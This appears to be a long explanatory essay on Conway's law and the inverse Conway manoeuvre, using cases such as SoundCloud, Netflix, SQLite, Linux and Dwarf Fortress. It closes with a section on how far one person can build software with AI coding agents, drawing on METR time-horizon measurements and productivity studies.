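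In a later Thoughtworks podcast, Fowler described three attitudes to the law. Some companies ignore it, and their teams struggle to build an architecture that doesn't suit the way they are organised. Others accept it. A friend of Fowler's became the architect of a large programme with six teams in different cities, and decided at once that the system would have six major subsystems, before he knew what they would be. Others use the inverse manoeuvre and change their teams to fit the architecture they want.

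To choose their architecture this way, companies first decide which modules they want and which of them need an interface. They then give each module to one team with all the skills to build and run it. Finally, they decide which teams need to talk to each other, and try to make sure the others don't have to.

### From layers to business areas

Suppose the furniture shop had originally divided its fifteen programmers by skill, with five front-end programmers building the pages customers see, five back-end programmers writing the rules that run on the shop's servers, and five database programmers looking after the stored records. To accept discount codes, the shop needs a box on the checkout page, a rule for working out the new price and a place to store the codes, so all three teams have to find time for the work. In the podcast, James Lewis of Thoughtworks recalled a client with similar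 teams that expected adding one field to a web form to take three to six months. A project manager would first have had to plan the work across the teams.

The shop now wants three modules, for search, checkout and delivery. It forms three new teams of five, each with one or two people from every old team, and plans to give each module its own pages, rules and records.

| Change | Teams involved before | Teams involved after |
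|---|---|---|
| Filter search results by colour | All three | Search |
| Accept discount codes | All three | Checkout |
| Let customers choose a delivery day when they pay | All three | Checkout, delivery |
| Show only sofas that can arrive by Friday | All three | Search, delivery |
| Give every page a new look | Front-end | All three |
| Install a new version of the database software | Database | All three |

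The first two changes now stay inside one team. The next two cross a new boundary between teams, because the delivery team has to tell the other two which days are free. The last two used to involve only one team and now involve all three.

Adding up the teams involved in each change gives 14 before the reorganisation and 12 after, so the shop gains very little on this list. It gains a lot if it makes changes like the first two every week and redesigns its pages every five years. Parnas told designers to work out which decisions were likely to change before drawing boundaries between modules, and managers need the same forecast before drawing boundaries between teams.

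### How much one team can keep in mind

Many managers learned about the manoeuvre from Skelton and Pais's *Team Topologies* (2019), a book on organising software teams. Its main example has four teams, each with its own front-end and back-end developers, who all pass their database changes to a single administrator. Skelton and Pais expect such a company to end up with four applications attached to one shared database. If it wants four independent services with separate data, they advise putting a database developer in each team.

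They also recommend limiting a team's responsibilities. They borrow the term cognitive load from the psychologist John Sweller, who defined it in 1988 as the total mental effort used in working memory, and apply it to whole teams. An extract from the book published by IT Revolution (2021) gives two examples. At the software company OutSystems, a team of eight that helped other programmers build and test their work kept taking on new duties, until its members were constantly switching between them and lost motivation. At IKEA in 2017, a successful mobile team had taken on so many products that some of its work was holding up the release of the rest. Its leaders persuaded the members that they had two products in one body of code, and split the team.

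A company therefore can't choose just any architecture and assign people to it. Each module has to be small enough for one team to understand. Skelton and Pais argue in *Monoliths vs. Microservices is Missing the Point* that a team has little chance of looking after a service it doesn't fully understand. They concede that a team's load and capacity are hard to quantify, so in practice the limit is a matter of judgement. They also treat a team's capacity as the sum of its members' capacities, which seems too generous, because five people who each understand a fifth of a module still have to spend time explaining their parts to one another. Coding agents may move the limit too, if they let people work safely on code they know less well.

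Skelton and Pais also want companies to restrict communication on purpose. They call it "a recipe for a mess" when everyone has to talk to everyone else. They allow two teams to deal with each other in three ways. The teams can collaborate closely, one can use what the other provides with little discussion, or one can help the other learn something. Most teams in their scheme handle one stream of business work from start to finish. A few support the others, including platform teams that provide shared services. In the furniture shop, a platform team could install the new database software, so the other teams would not have to do the work in the last row of the table.

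Restricting communication is risky because engineers can learn to ignore things that later become important, as Henderson and Clark described at companies that made chip-making machines. Skelton and Pais partly address this by recommending that teams collaborate closely while a company is still exploring a product or technology and have less contact once it is established, but somebody still has to notice when an established product has become uncertain again.

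### Microservices and the case of SoundCloud

The manoeuvre spread together with microservices, small programs that teams can release separately. Lewis and Fowler connected the two in an influential article, *Microservices* (2014). They observed that companies often divide a large application's developers into teams for the user interface, the server and the database, so even simple changes become cross-team projects. Capable teams avoid this by putting each new business rule into whichever layer they control, which scatters the rules across the application. Lewis and Fowler recommended building services around business capabilities instead, with all the necessary skills in each team.

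A company could divide a single large program, a *monolith*, in the same way. Lewis and Fowler thought that this takes more discipline, because programmers can easily reach across a boundary inside one program, whereas separate services can only exchange messages through an explicit interface. Microservices therefore protect the boundaries between teams, but messages between services are slower than calls within a program. Moving a responsibility from one service to another is also harder, which makes it harder to correct a boundary that is in the wrong place.

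SoundCloud, a music streaming company in Berlin, went through this from about 2011. *How we ended up with microservices* (2015), written by the engineer responsible for the change, describes two teams in separate buildings. The App team ran the monolith and the Web team was writing a new website, and they communicated mainly through chat and task lists. A new feature took about two months to reach users. Of its 47 days in engineering, people worked on it for 11, and it spent the other 36 waiting for somebody to be free.

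SoundCloud first paired a back-end developer with a front-end developer until their feature was finished. Each person spent more time on a feature than before, but features were finished much sooner. The App team had sat around one table and known what the others were doing, but developers who left it to join a pair lost that contact. Misunderstandings led to faulty releases, so the company required a second engineer to approve every change, and changes waited about eight days for approval.

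The company next began building new features as separate services. Two teams of two engineers delivered the first big project this way ahead of its deadline. But the old features stayed in the monolith, because people moved from task to task and nobody felt responsible enough for any old code to risk extracting it. When attempts to agree on sensible groupings failed, the engineer in charge split the developers into teams of three or four and gave each team a "semi-randomly" chosen set of modules to own, and to repair when something broke. Most of the modules the company was still revising were soon extracted from the monolith.

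The manoeuvre was at its most effective here, even though nobody had found the ideal boundaries. The boundaries still mattered, because one team had received most of the basic records, such as tracks and users, and was so busy with emergencies that it had no time or incentive to extract them from the monolith, which was still running in 2015. The account also comes with a warning that it oversimplifies a fairly chaotic sequence of events and contains a good deal of revisionism.

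Netflix later moved people in nearly the opposite direction. In 2020, three of its teams maintained about 20 tools that engineers used to find faults in the company's systems. The teams' independence fit the advice in *Team Topologies*, but users had to repeat the same query in one tool after another, and even the date pickers worked differently. The teams tried linking the tools, but needed several meetings to agree on a format for the links. According to *Pulling an Inverse Conway Maneuver at Netflix* (2023), management then reorganised the teams before anyone had discussed whether to build or buy a replacement. A new team became responsible for one unified tool, and the back-end engineers for each kind of data were now in other teams.

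Netflix therefore accepted the split between front end and back end that SoundCloud had worked to remove. Its managers knew that features needing both sides would take longer, but thought a unified tool was worth the delay. Like SoundCloud, Netflix had moved slow communication between teams to where it mattered less to the company.

### When the system does not follow

At first, the reorganisation makes things worse for the furniture shop. The software still has three layers and all the records are still in one database, so the search team can't change how the shop stores its products without asking the checkout and delivery teams. The database programmers who used to coordinate such changes at one table now work in three different teams.

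Allan Kelly, a software consultant, thinks that over time companies tend to fit their teams to their old software. In *Conway's Law v. Software Architecture*, he imagines a database specialist, a back-end programmer and a front-end programmer writing a system in three layers. Years later all three have left, and each layer has become so complicated that only a specialist can maintain it, so the company has to hire three specialists again, whether or not three layers were ever a good idea. Kelly calls this the reverse of Conway's law. De Pauw quotes a version of it: "organisations with long-lived systems will adopt a structure modelled on the system".

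James Coplien and Neil Harrison wrote in 2004 that the organisation must be compatible with the system. If the architecture is still a plan, their principle supports the inverse manoeuvre, in which managers shape the teams to fit the plan. If the architecture already exists, it supports leaving the teams alone until the software has changed. De Pauw reconciles the two positions by arguing that the teams shape the system at first, but that fewer ways of organising them remain workable as the system's parts become more tightly coupled. De Pauw concludes that the manoeuvre suits new or flexible systems and fails on rigid old ones. LeRoy and Simons had proposed it for the rigid old ones, although only as a starting point.

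Mathias Verraes, another consultant, makes a similar argument from experience in *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs* (2022). He describes a company in a heavily regulated field whose founders agreed that the engineers would not need to understand the regulations. The engineers built general tools for making forms and rules, and experts in the field used them to create features for customers. This was fast for anything the tools could do, but everything else had to go to the engineers, who needed a budget for it and often took shortcuts that made the next change harder. The software matched the founders' division of labour, as Conway would have expected, but by then it was too rigid for rearranging the teams to help.

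Verraes therefore adds the condition that a design follows the organisation's communication only as far as the design is flexible. Conway's own condition was that the law holds to the extent that the organisation is inflexible. Together, these conditions suggest that rearranging teams to change the architecture works best where managers can easily change both the teams and the code, which is where they need it least. Conway told Verraes that the relationship is "a constraint and no more", and that what people can change by altering one side depends on the case.

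This argument also rests on anecdotes. Verraes says that reorganising the company could not have worked, but he doesn't report a failed attempt. The nearest thing to one is a remark by another client's technology chief: "We reorganised, but the system didn't get the memo."

### Code by people who have left

Reorganising also can't restore conversations with people who have left the company. Smallshire's *Predictive Models of Development Teams and the Systems They Build* estimates how much of a system's code was written by people who have left. It assumes that a developer is equally likely to leave on any day and that half of any group leaves within 3.2 years, a figure based on the little research available. On those assumptions, about 34 per cent of an original team would remain after five years and about 1 per cent after twenty.

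Smallshire then simulated teams of seven in which a new developer of randomly chosen productivity replaced each one who left, and everyone worked more slowly as the code grew. Across a thousand simulated three-year projects, 11 people on average contributed to the code, and the final team had written 70 per cent of it. In one five-year run, 19 people contributed and the final team had written 37 per cent. After twenty years, the current team had on average written about a fifth of the code.

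He concluded that software reflects the structure of the organisation "integrated over time", so old systems preserve the arrangements of teams that no longer exist. This would explain why a reorganisation has so little immediate effect. If the furniture shop's code is twenty years old, its three new teams will shape the code they write, but most of the code they work with will still follow the boundaries of earlier teams.

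The model is simple. It tracks only who wrote the code and leaves out modules, communication between teams and reorganisations, so the conclusion about structure is an inference. Smallshire also assumed that a developer's code stays in the system unchanged after they leave, which exaggerates how long old work lasts in a system that people often rewrite. But the turnover is real, as few of Vista's engineers had worked on the same code for the previous release.

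### How good is the evidence?

Most of the evidence for the manoeuvre comes from people who took part in it. Skelton and Pais cite Adidas, which reorganised its software developers into teams aligned with the business, supported by a central platform team, and then released its digital products sixty times as often. But Adidas had bought most of its software from one supplier, and it began writing its own at the same time as the reorganisation. That change alone could account for much of the improvement.

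LeRoy later became the technology chief of Grainger, an American distributor of industrial supplies. His *From MacGyver to Marie Kondo* (LeRoy, 2025) reports that Grainger split parts of its old online shop into small services, such as search, checkout and order history, and that work confined to the new services was three to five times faster than work that touched the old system. He credited the size of the services and better automation and working practices, and didn't mention the arrangement of teams. The comparison also favours the new services if the hardest changes still involve the old system.

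At Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, the software changed first. Peters (2024), in *Microservice Teams*, said that the company took about a year to move its products to a new cloud architecture, and that changing how its teams worked took much longer. Atlassian first moved its best programmers into a separate project, so its teams did not stay entirely the same. Still, the case shows that a company can get a large part of a new architecture before most of its teams match it. The teams that now own the new services still depend on each other so much that Peters told the audience, "there is no autonomy for developer teams."

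These reports show that some companies rearranged their teams and were pleased with the result. They can't show how often rearranging teams works, because managers seldom give conference talks about reorganisations that had no effect.

Skelton and Pais also cite *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, which reports that its findings "lend support" to the manoeuvre. The book relies on surveys of people who work in technology. Such surveys can show that companies do better when their teams can finish work without much discussion with other teams, but not whether those companies came to have such teams by reorganising, by rewriting their software or by being well run in general. MacCormack and colleagues, whom Skelton and Pais also cite, compared products from different kinds of organisation and did not follow any organisation through a change of structure. A fairer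 test would take companies with similar software, only some of which rearranged their teams, and measure how the dependencies in their code changed over the following years.

Advocates of the manoeuvre would say that this test separates changes to teams and software that belong together. Fowler warns in his entry on the law that reorganising won't instantly fix a rigid system, and he said in the podcast that teams and architecture have to evolve "hand in hand". Ian Cartwright, another Thoughtworks consultant, recommends replacing old systems in parts and delivering each part as it is finished (Cartwright (2024), in *Patterns of Legacy Displacement*). The furniture shop could first move the records of delivery days out of the shared database, then hand them to the delivery team, and only then form the other two teams. SoundCloud's experience fits this advice, since adding new services did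 not by itself move the old features, many of which moved only after teams owned them.

The reply is sensible, but it means the manoeuvre does less than its name suggests. If managers have to redesign the software anyway, then reorganising teams helps people carry out a design but doesn't produce one by itself. Companies also have to keep reorganising, because dependencies keep shifting, as they did in the projects that Cataldo and Herbsleb studied.

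## What does the law say about a system designed by one person?

A *sole owner* is one person who designs, builds and runs a whole system without a team. Suppose Dana had written the furniture shop's website, payments, invoicing and warehouse programs alone. Conway's rule maps each module to whoever designed it, so the whole system maps to a single point, Dana. Every interface between the programs is then internal to Dana, just as the one between payments and invoicing was internal to the payments team.

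The rule holds whichever modules Dana connects. Four modules make six pairs, and each pair either has an interface or doesn't, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible designs. If an interface requires its designers to talk, as Conway assumed, we can count how many of the 64 each organisation could produce.

| Who designs the four modules | Pairs that could have an interface | Possible designs |
|---|---|---|
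| Three teams, all in contact | 6 | 64 |
| Three teams, but website and warehouse never talk | 5 | 32 |
| Three teams, none in contact | 1 | 2 |
| Dana alone | 6 | 64 |

Dana can't break Conway's law, but the law doesn't predict which of the 64 designs Dana will choose. Three teams in constant contact could also produce any of the 64, though they would need a lot of meetings. Yourdon and Constantine reported a stronger wording, in which every group produces exactly one module. That version predicts that Dana will write one undivided program. In the joke about compilers, a lone programmer would write a one-pass compiler, or a compiler with no passes under Cheatham's amendment.

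Socio-technical congruence is also undefined for one person. If Dana changes the checkout page, the refunds file and the stock list, the task assignment table has one row of three 1s. Multiplying it by the earlier table of files that changed together gives 10, 9 and 3, which the last step of the formula adds up to 22. That is the only cell in the table of coordination requirements, for Dana's need to coordinate with Dana. No pair of people needs to coordinate and no pair does, so congruence is 0/0.

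Treating it as 100 per cent would make every solo project look perfectly coordinated, but the checkout page and the refunds file still tend to change together. If Dana changes a price rule in one and forgets the other, customers will get the wrong refund. Propagation cost compares files rather than people, so it would at least show the link if one file calls the other. However, MacCormack and colleagues left out projects with only one or two developers, so much of the evidence on solo design comes from the designers' own accounts.

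### What limits one designer

The designers Conway described could delegate when a system became too complicated for them, but a sole owner has to simplify it or lose control of it.

*Every Man a Microservice*, an essay that draws on the early years of Amazon's cloud business, estimates from experience that a full-time developer can keep a complete picture of the modules, interfaces, data and design decisions, though not every line, in a few tens of thousands of lines of code. One person can own far more code than that. Tarn Adams began work on the computer game Dwarf Fortress in 2002 and was still its only programmer in 2021. In Stack Overflow's *700,000 lines of code, 20 years, and one developer* (2021), he put it at roughly 711,000 lines, which he counted by searching for semicolons. He can't keep it all in his head, and most of his changes fall in what he calls an "active molten core",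 which he knows much better than the rest. The limit therefore seems to apply to how much code a person can confidently change in a given month, and a sole owner can keep much more if most of it stays the same.

A designer's habits and beliefs also shape a system. Seltzer and Bostic built much of Berkeley DB, a library that stores data for other programs, and they suggest extending Conway's law to cover the "internal biases and philosophies" of a system's designers. Seltzer thinks file systems and databases are fundamentally the same, and Bostic prefers to build large things from small, simple tools. Their database is a set of components that programmers can use separately. Richard Hipp had built compilers before he wrote the database engine SQLite. According to CoRecursive's *The Untold Story of SQLite*, he treated each database query as a small program and wrote a compiler to translate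 it into instructions. He says SQLite and Postgres, a much larger database, began with different designs and converged on the same ideas for making queries faster. This is presumably because both had to solve the same problem.

In Conway's terms, a sole owner is also rarely alone, because most programs use code that other people wrote. GSI's *Lecture Summary* reports an argument by the programmer Casey Muratori that libraries, game engines and package managers (tools that install other people's code) act like additional organisation charts. The designer can't freely negotiate across the boundary each one creates. SQLite's first version stored its data with a borrowed library called GDBM, which could look up a record by its exact key but couldn't search a range. With GDBM, the furniture shop could have looked up sofa number 412, but couldn't have searched for all the sofas priced between 500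 and 800 euros.

Hipp considered replacing it with Berkeley DB. In Stack Overflow's *Supporting the world's most-used database engine through 2050* (2024), he recalled reading the documentation several times and deciding that he would have to write test programs to work out the details, so he wrote his own storage module instead. A published interface is supposed to save people a conversation, but this one left too much unclear. Hipp later wrote his own version control system too. Few sole owners could do all this, so most will probably keep designing around other people's boundaries.

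### Becoming a stranger to your own code

Familiarity with code affects how people change it. Softpanorama's *Conway law*, a web page that reprints Conway's article, gives the example of Joe, who has written a piece of code that now needs a new feature. Joe would probably expand what he wrote, while his colleague Jane might build a second piece next to it because she is afraid of breaking his code. The design therefore depends on who adds the feature.

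A sole owner starts out as Joe but turns into Jane after a few years. Hipp says he looks at code he wrote two years earlier and wonders, "What idiot wrote this?" When Adams returns to parts of his game he hasn't touched for a decade, he needs several searches to find the right place. The interviewer told Hipp about a remark that Adams' project has three people on it, the past, present and future Adams, who don't always work well together.

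These three can communicate in only one direction. Dana can leave a note for the Dana of 2030, who can't ask what it meant. Hipp therefore insists on comments that explain why the code does something and what constrains it, since he can read the code to see what it does. If Conway was right that people who can't talk have trouble connecting their modules, something similar may happen within one person's work over the years, as the author adds new code beside old code they no longer dare to touch. Adams has "a few really crusty bits" that he hasn't looked at since before the first release in 2006. But this extension of the law is a conjecture, and a few old pieces of code don't show that a program's modules correspond to periods of its author's life.

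### One mind and ten people

Brooks thought that a single designer was an advantage. To him, the most important consideration in system design was *conceptual integrity*, which means that a system reflects one set of design ideas throughout. He would rather leave out a good feature than include one that doesn't fit. He contrasted most European cathedrals, which combine the styles of several generations, with Reims, where eight generations of builders gave up some of their own ideas to keep the original plan. He concluded that conceptual integrity requires a design to come from "one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds."

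Brooks thought a small team would be too slow to build a very large system. He estimated that OS/360 had taken about 5,000 person-years. Suppose ten excellent people had built it instead, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and the reduced communication in a small team had made them another seven times as productive. They would still have needed 5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, and the product might have been obsolete by then.

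He therefore favoured a proposal by Harlan Mills to organise programmers like a surgical team. One person, the surgeon, writes the specification and designs, codes, tests and documents the program. A copilot knows all the code and argues about the design, but the surgeon doesn't have to take the advice. The other eight support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language.

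Unlike two ordinary partners, a surgeon and copilot don't divide the program between them, so they don't have to agree on interfaces or settle their differences by compromise. By Conway's rule, every module the team produces maps to the surgeon, even though ten people work on it. On a project of 200 people, only the twenty surgeons would have to coordinate, which makes 190 pairs instead of 19,900. Brooks thought they would also need a system architect above them to keep the system consistent. He knew of only one test of the surgical team, on a small project, where it worked extremely well.

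### Coherent or tangled?

Brooks's argument suggests that a system owned by one person will be coherent. Unmitigated Risk's *Conway's Law Is Dying* makes this prediction too. It argues that large companies struggle with problems that cross departments because people guard their territory, and points to Google, which at one time had nearly a dozen messaging apps. If one person is the entire organisation chart, there are no such battles and "the product stays coherent". The essay doesn't examine any particular one-person product, so it offers a reason to expect coherence but no evidence of it.

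The programmer Swizec Teller expects the opposite inside the code. In *Software architecture IS Conway's Law*, he writes that three to five people who want to work on a feature at once must first split it into components and agree on the interfaces, or they will get in each other's way. Someone working alone can skip this. Keeping the calculations apart from the code that draws the page feels silly when the same person writes both, so everything ends up in one 500-line component that its author can't understand three months later. Teller suggests that solo programmers "Conway's Law with yourself" by breaking the work into small steps that each leave the program working and useful.

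These predictions can both come true because they concern different things. Brooks used "conceptual integrity" mainly to mean what the user sees. He used "architecture" to mean the full specification of the user interface, so a clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob, however it works inside. Dana's shop might swap an armchair for a sofa without trouble because one piece of code handles the price, the card payment and the stock, but that code might be very hard to change.

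A few well-documented systems from before coding agents allow a rough test, but all of them survived. Adams has a folder of about 90 side projects, none close to release, and the failures of other solo programmers are just as hard to see.

### SQLite and Berkeley DB

Hipp started SQLite in 2000, when a government funding gap left him without work. He had been leading a team that wrote software for a warship, and their program failed whenever the ship's database server did. He wanted an engine that read its data directly from the disk.

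SQLite's documentation describes an orderly design, not the tangle that Teller's argument would suggest. It lists the modules of version 3.0: a tokenizer that splits a query into words, a parser that works out what they mean, a code generator that turns the query into instructions, and a virtual machine that carries them out. Below these are modules for arranging the data in trees, moving blocks of it to and from the disk, and dealing with the operating system. Several modules have their interface in a separate file, and the virtual machine also has a file of private definitions that the rest of the program isn't meant to use. This is the kind of separation Parnas recommended. If we count SQLite as one person's work, its design also refutes the strong version of Conway's law.

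That is only roughly true. Hipp brought in three former colleagues after Motorola offered him a contract, around 2001 or 2002, before SQLite version 3 came out in 2004, though earlier versions were similar according to the documentation. A list of modules shows little about how many calls run between them, and MacCormack and colleagues found managers who overestimated how modular their designs were. Compilers conventionally have a tokenizer, a parser and a code generator, so Hipp may have taken some of his module boundaries from other people's compilers.

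Having one main designer did not keep the design consistent either. Hipp was once describing a new feature to a group at AOL, the internet company that was about to hire him. The feature let one program create a temporary index, a sorted list for finding records quickly, on a table that several programs shared. Explaining it made him realise that the index would go out of date if another program changed the table, a contradiction he had missed while building the feature.

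Keeping the design coherent has also meant refusing features and outside code. Hipp told DNSFilter, a web-filtering company, that keeping SQLite simple is "a constant struggle", and he wishes he had refused more features. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the project still takes no outside code without prior agreement or legal paperwork. Hipp's team sometimes likes a proposed feature but writes its own version from scratch, partly because of copyright and partly because Hipp expects contributors to maintain their code for the next 25 years.

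Seltzer and Bostic drew boundaries on purpose because they thought that complex software without them turns into "unmaintainable piles of glop". They wrote a complete manual for each of Berkeley DB's main components before writing any of its code. Writing the manuals first makes a pair of designers define interfaces, much as Teller's meeting makes a team define them, and one person could do it too. But they report that the design decayed with every change over twenty years. For example, they left the list that matches database files to numbers inside the logging module, where it didn't belong, and moved it out only after repeatedly fixing bugs in it.

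The structure of Berkeley DB also slightly resembles how its authors divided the work. Seltzer wrote one method of storing data and Mike Olson, a fellow student, wrote another, and the two became separate parts behind a common interface. But the methods work so differently that a single author would probably have separated them too.

### Linux and MINIX

If the organisation determined the design, two systems that each had a single leading designer should look alike, but MINIX and Linux did not. Both began as hobbies. Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor of computer science, wrote MINIX, a small operating system for students. It used a microkernel design, in which the file system and memory management ran as separate programs that exchanged messages through a small central one. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, wrote Linux as a monolithic system, with all of these functions in one large program.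 In a 1992 argument with Torvalds, reprinted in O'Reilly's *The Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate* (1999), Tanenbaum called the monolithic design "a giant step back into the 1970s".

Torvalds agreed that microkernels were nicer in theory. He had written Linux partly to learn about his own computer, which had an Intel 386 processor, and he thought using the processor's features directly made the design much simpler. Tanenbaum wanted students to be able to run MINIX on the cheapest machines. The two systems differed because their designers had different purposes, opinions and hardware. The comparison isn't perfect, since other people had contributed to MINIX by then, but it is consistent with the count in which one designer can choose any of the 64 designs.

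"Monolithic" describes how a system runs, and a programmer can still divide its source code into clear modules. Early Linux apparently had few of them. Torvalds (1999) recalled in *The Linux Edge* that a group of programmers rewrote much of the system to run it on a different processor. When work began in 1993 on a version for a third processor, he realised that he couldn't manage three separate bodies of code. He rewrote the system to have a large shared part and separate parts for each processor. Version 2.0 later added modules that users can load while the system is running, so that people could work on different modules without interfering with each other.

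Torvalds attributed the rewrite to the needs of "a growing community of developers". Without modules, he wrote, he would have had to check every changed file for effects on everything else. Of these cases, this one best supports Teller's prediction, because the clear boundaries came when other people did. But the new processors arrived at the same time, and a sole owner who had to support three of them would also have wanted to keep the differences in one place. Torvalds wrote that managing people and managing code led to the same decision, so we can't separate the two causes from his account. MacCormack and colleagues measured Linux's low propagation cost after many people had joined, so it is little evidence about the system that Torvalds wrote alone.

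### Dwarf Fortress

In 2021, Adams was the closest of these designers to being a sole owner, although his brother helped design the game. He calls the code "a mess that's accreted over time". Dwarf Fortress simulates a fantasy world, and at first every place in it had two coordinates. When Adams added a third, for height, he spent weeks going through all the logic that used the first two and working out where the new one belonged. Parnas would have put the handling of positions in one module, so that most of this code didn't depend on the number of coordinates.

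Adams also regrets sorting the game's objects into a strict hierarchy of types, which made it hard to create something that behaves partly like one type and partly like another. He later made a flexible "tool" type that can be a stepladder or a beehive, and wishes that every crafted object worked that way. He could make such changes without asking anyone, but he had to do all the work himself.

This case also fits the coherence prediction well. Adams told Game Developer that he tries to keep the whole structure in mind when he adds a feature, so that boats, for instance, will fit in with exploration and trade. His favourite bug shows how closely the parts of the game are connected. Cats were dying on tavern floors because they had walked through spilled alcohol and licked their paws. A wrong number in the cleaning code made them swallow far too much, which gave them alcohol poisoning, whose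 symptoms Adams had added while improving venomous creatures.

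## How much of a system can one person build with AI?

By 2021, Adams had spent nineteen years writing Dwarf Fortress by hand. In late 2026, a sole owner can have coding agents write nearly all the code. With their help, one person can often build a new program with clear requirements that would once have taken a team. There is much weaker evidence that one person can do the same for a large system that has to keep changing for years. Somebody still has to decide what the system should do, check the agents' code and understand it when it breaks.

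### What agents finish on their own

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take, then has an agent attempt the same tasks several times. An agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a person twelve hours, and usually finishes them several times faster.

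A model that succeeds half the time may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative. However, METR had few tasks that long, so its estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now calls its measurements above 16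 hours unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most work and easier to check with a program. The people timed on them know no more about the project than a new hire would. Dana knows the furniture shop well and might need three hours for a change that would take a newcomer twelve, so an agent with a twelve-hour horizon would save Dana less than twelve hours on it.

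OpenAI has published figures from its own researchers' work, which is messier. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a November follow-up, OpenAI reported that agents completed nearly half of the tasks delegated to them without anyone stepping in, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

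| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If Dana delegated ten three-hour tasks at October's rate, agents would finish four or five and Dana would have to step in on the rest. The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement since March may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

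Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the same OpenAI data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too optimistic. Naam converted another organisation's index of model capability into METR hours and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success for the best models in September. OpenAI's horizon for its internal work was about twelve minutes, 133 times shorter, and Google's was about nine minutes, 177 times shorter. Part of the gap may come from delegated tasks that nobody could have completed, and the 26.7 hours are an extrapolation. Still, if agents reach 80 per cent only on tasks of a few minutes, their owner can't leave them unsupervised on work that has to be right.

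Agents' abilities are also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

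METR has started to test judgement directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. One task required models to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

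A sole owner supplies that judgement, so what a person and an agent produce together matters more than what the agent does alone. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that adapts an AI model to new data. METR randomly assigned them Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered one task with an easily measured goal and had no group without AI, but it shows how much a newer model can add within a year.

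### Can AI replace a colleague?

Colleagues also contribute knowledge, so a website programmer who takes over the warehouse program loses access to what the warehouse team knows about how sofas get onto lorries, unless the AI can supply it.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested something close to this in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 field experiment with 776 professionals at the household goods company Procter & Gamble. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant, and they spent a day developing proposals for real product problems. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges rated the proposals. The table gives the average quality relative to people working alone without AI, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

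| Who wrote the proposal | Improvement in quality |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 |

One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it, and giving that person a colleague raised the average very little. But pairs with AI were more likely to produce the very best proposals.

Without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, so the designs followed the departments, as Conway's law predicts. With AI, both groups wrote balanced proposals. The assistant either gave them some of what they would have learned by talking to the other department or simply wrote the balanced parts itself. Either way, not talking to the other department limited the designs less than Conway would have expected.

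But the participants only wrote proposals, and a proposal can sound balanced while missing something an experienced chemist would have noticed. Software has to work, so mistakes show up sooner, but it also has to keep working after the day is over.

Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues studied open-source developers in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024). GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code, had given the maintainers of the most popular projects free access to its coding assistant, Copilot. The researchers compared developers who only just qualified with those who only just missed out, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Over two years, developers with Copilot increased the share of their activity spent on coding by about 12 per cent and reduced the share spent on project management by about 25 per cent. They also worked more on their own and less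 with others.

This is the best evidence that AI reduces collaboration in ordinary software work, because the developers didn't choose which side of the threshold they were on. But Copilot at the time mostly suggested the next few lines of code. The result also doesn't show whether the project management became unnecessary, fell to somebody else, or was left undone, as when a developer stops answering bug reports to spend more time coding.

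*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (December 2025) reports similar changes among the company's own staff, based on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Many said they now worked outside their speciality, with back-end engineers building user interfaces, for example. Some took questions to Claude that they would once have asked a colleague. About 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done, yet most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. These figures are the employees' own estimates, and their employer sells Claude.

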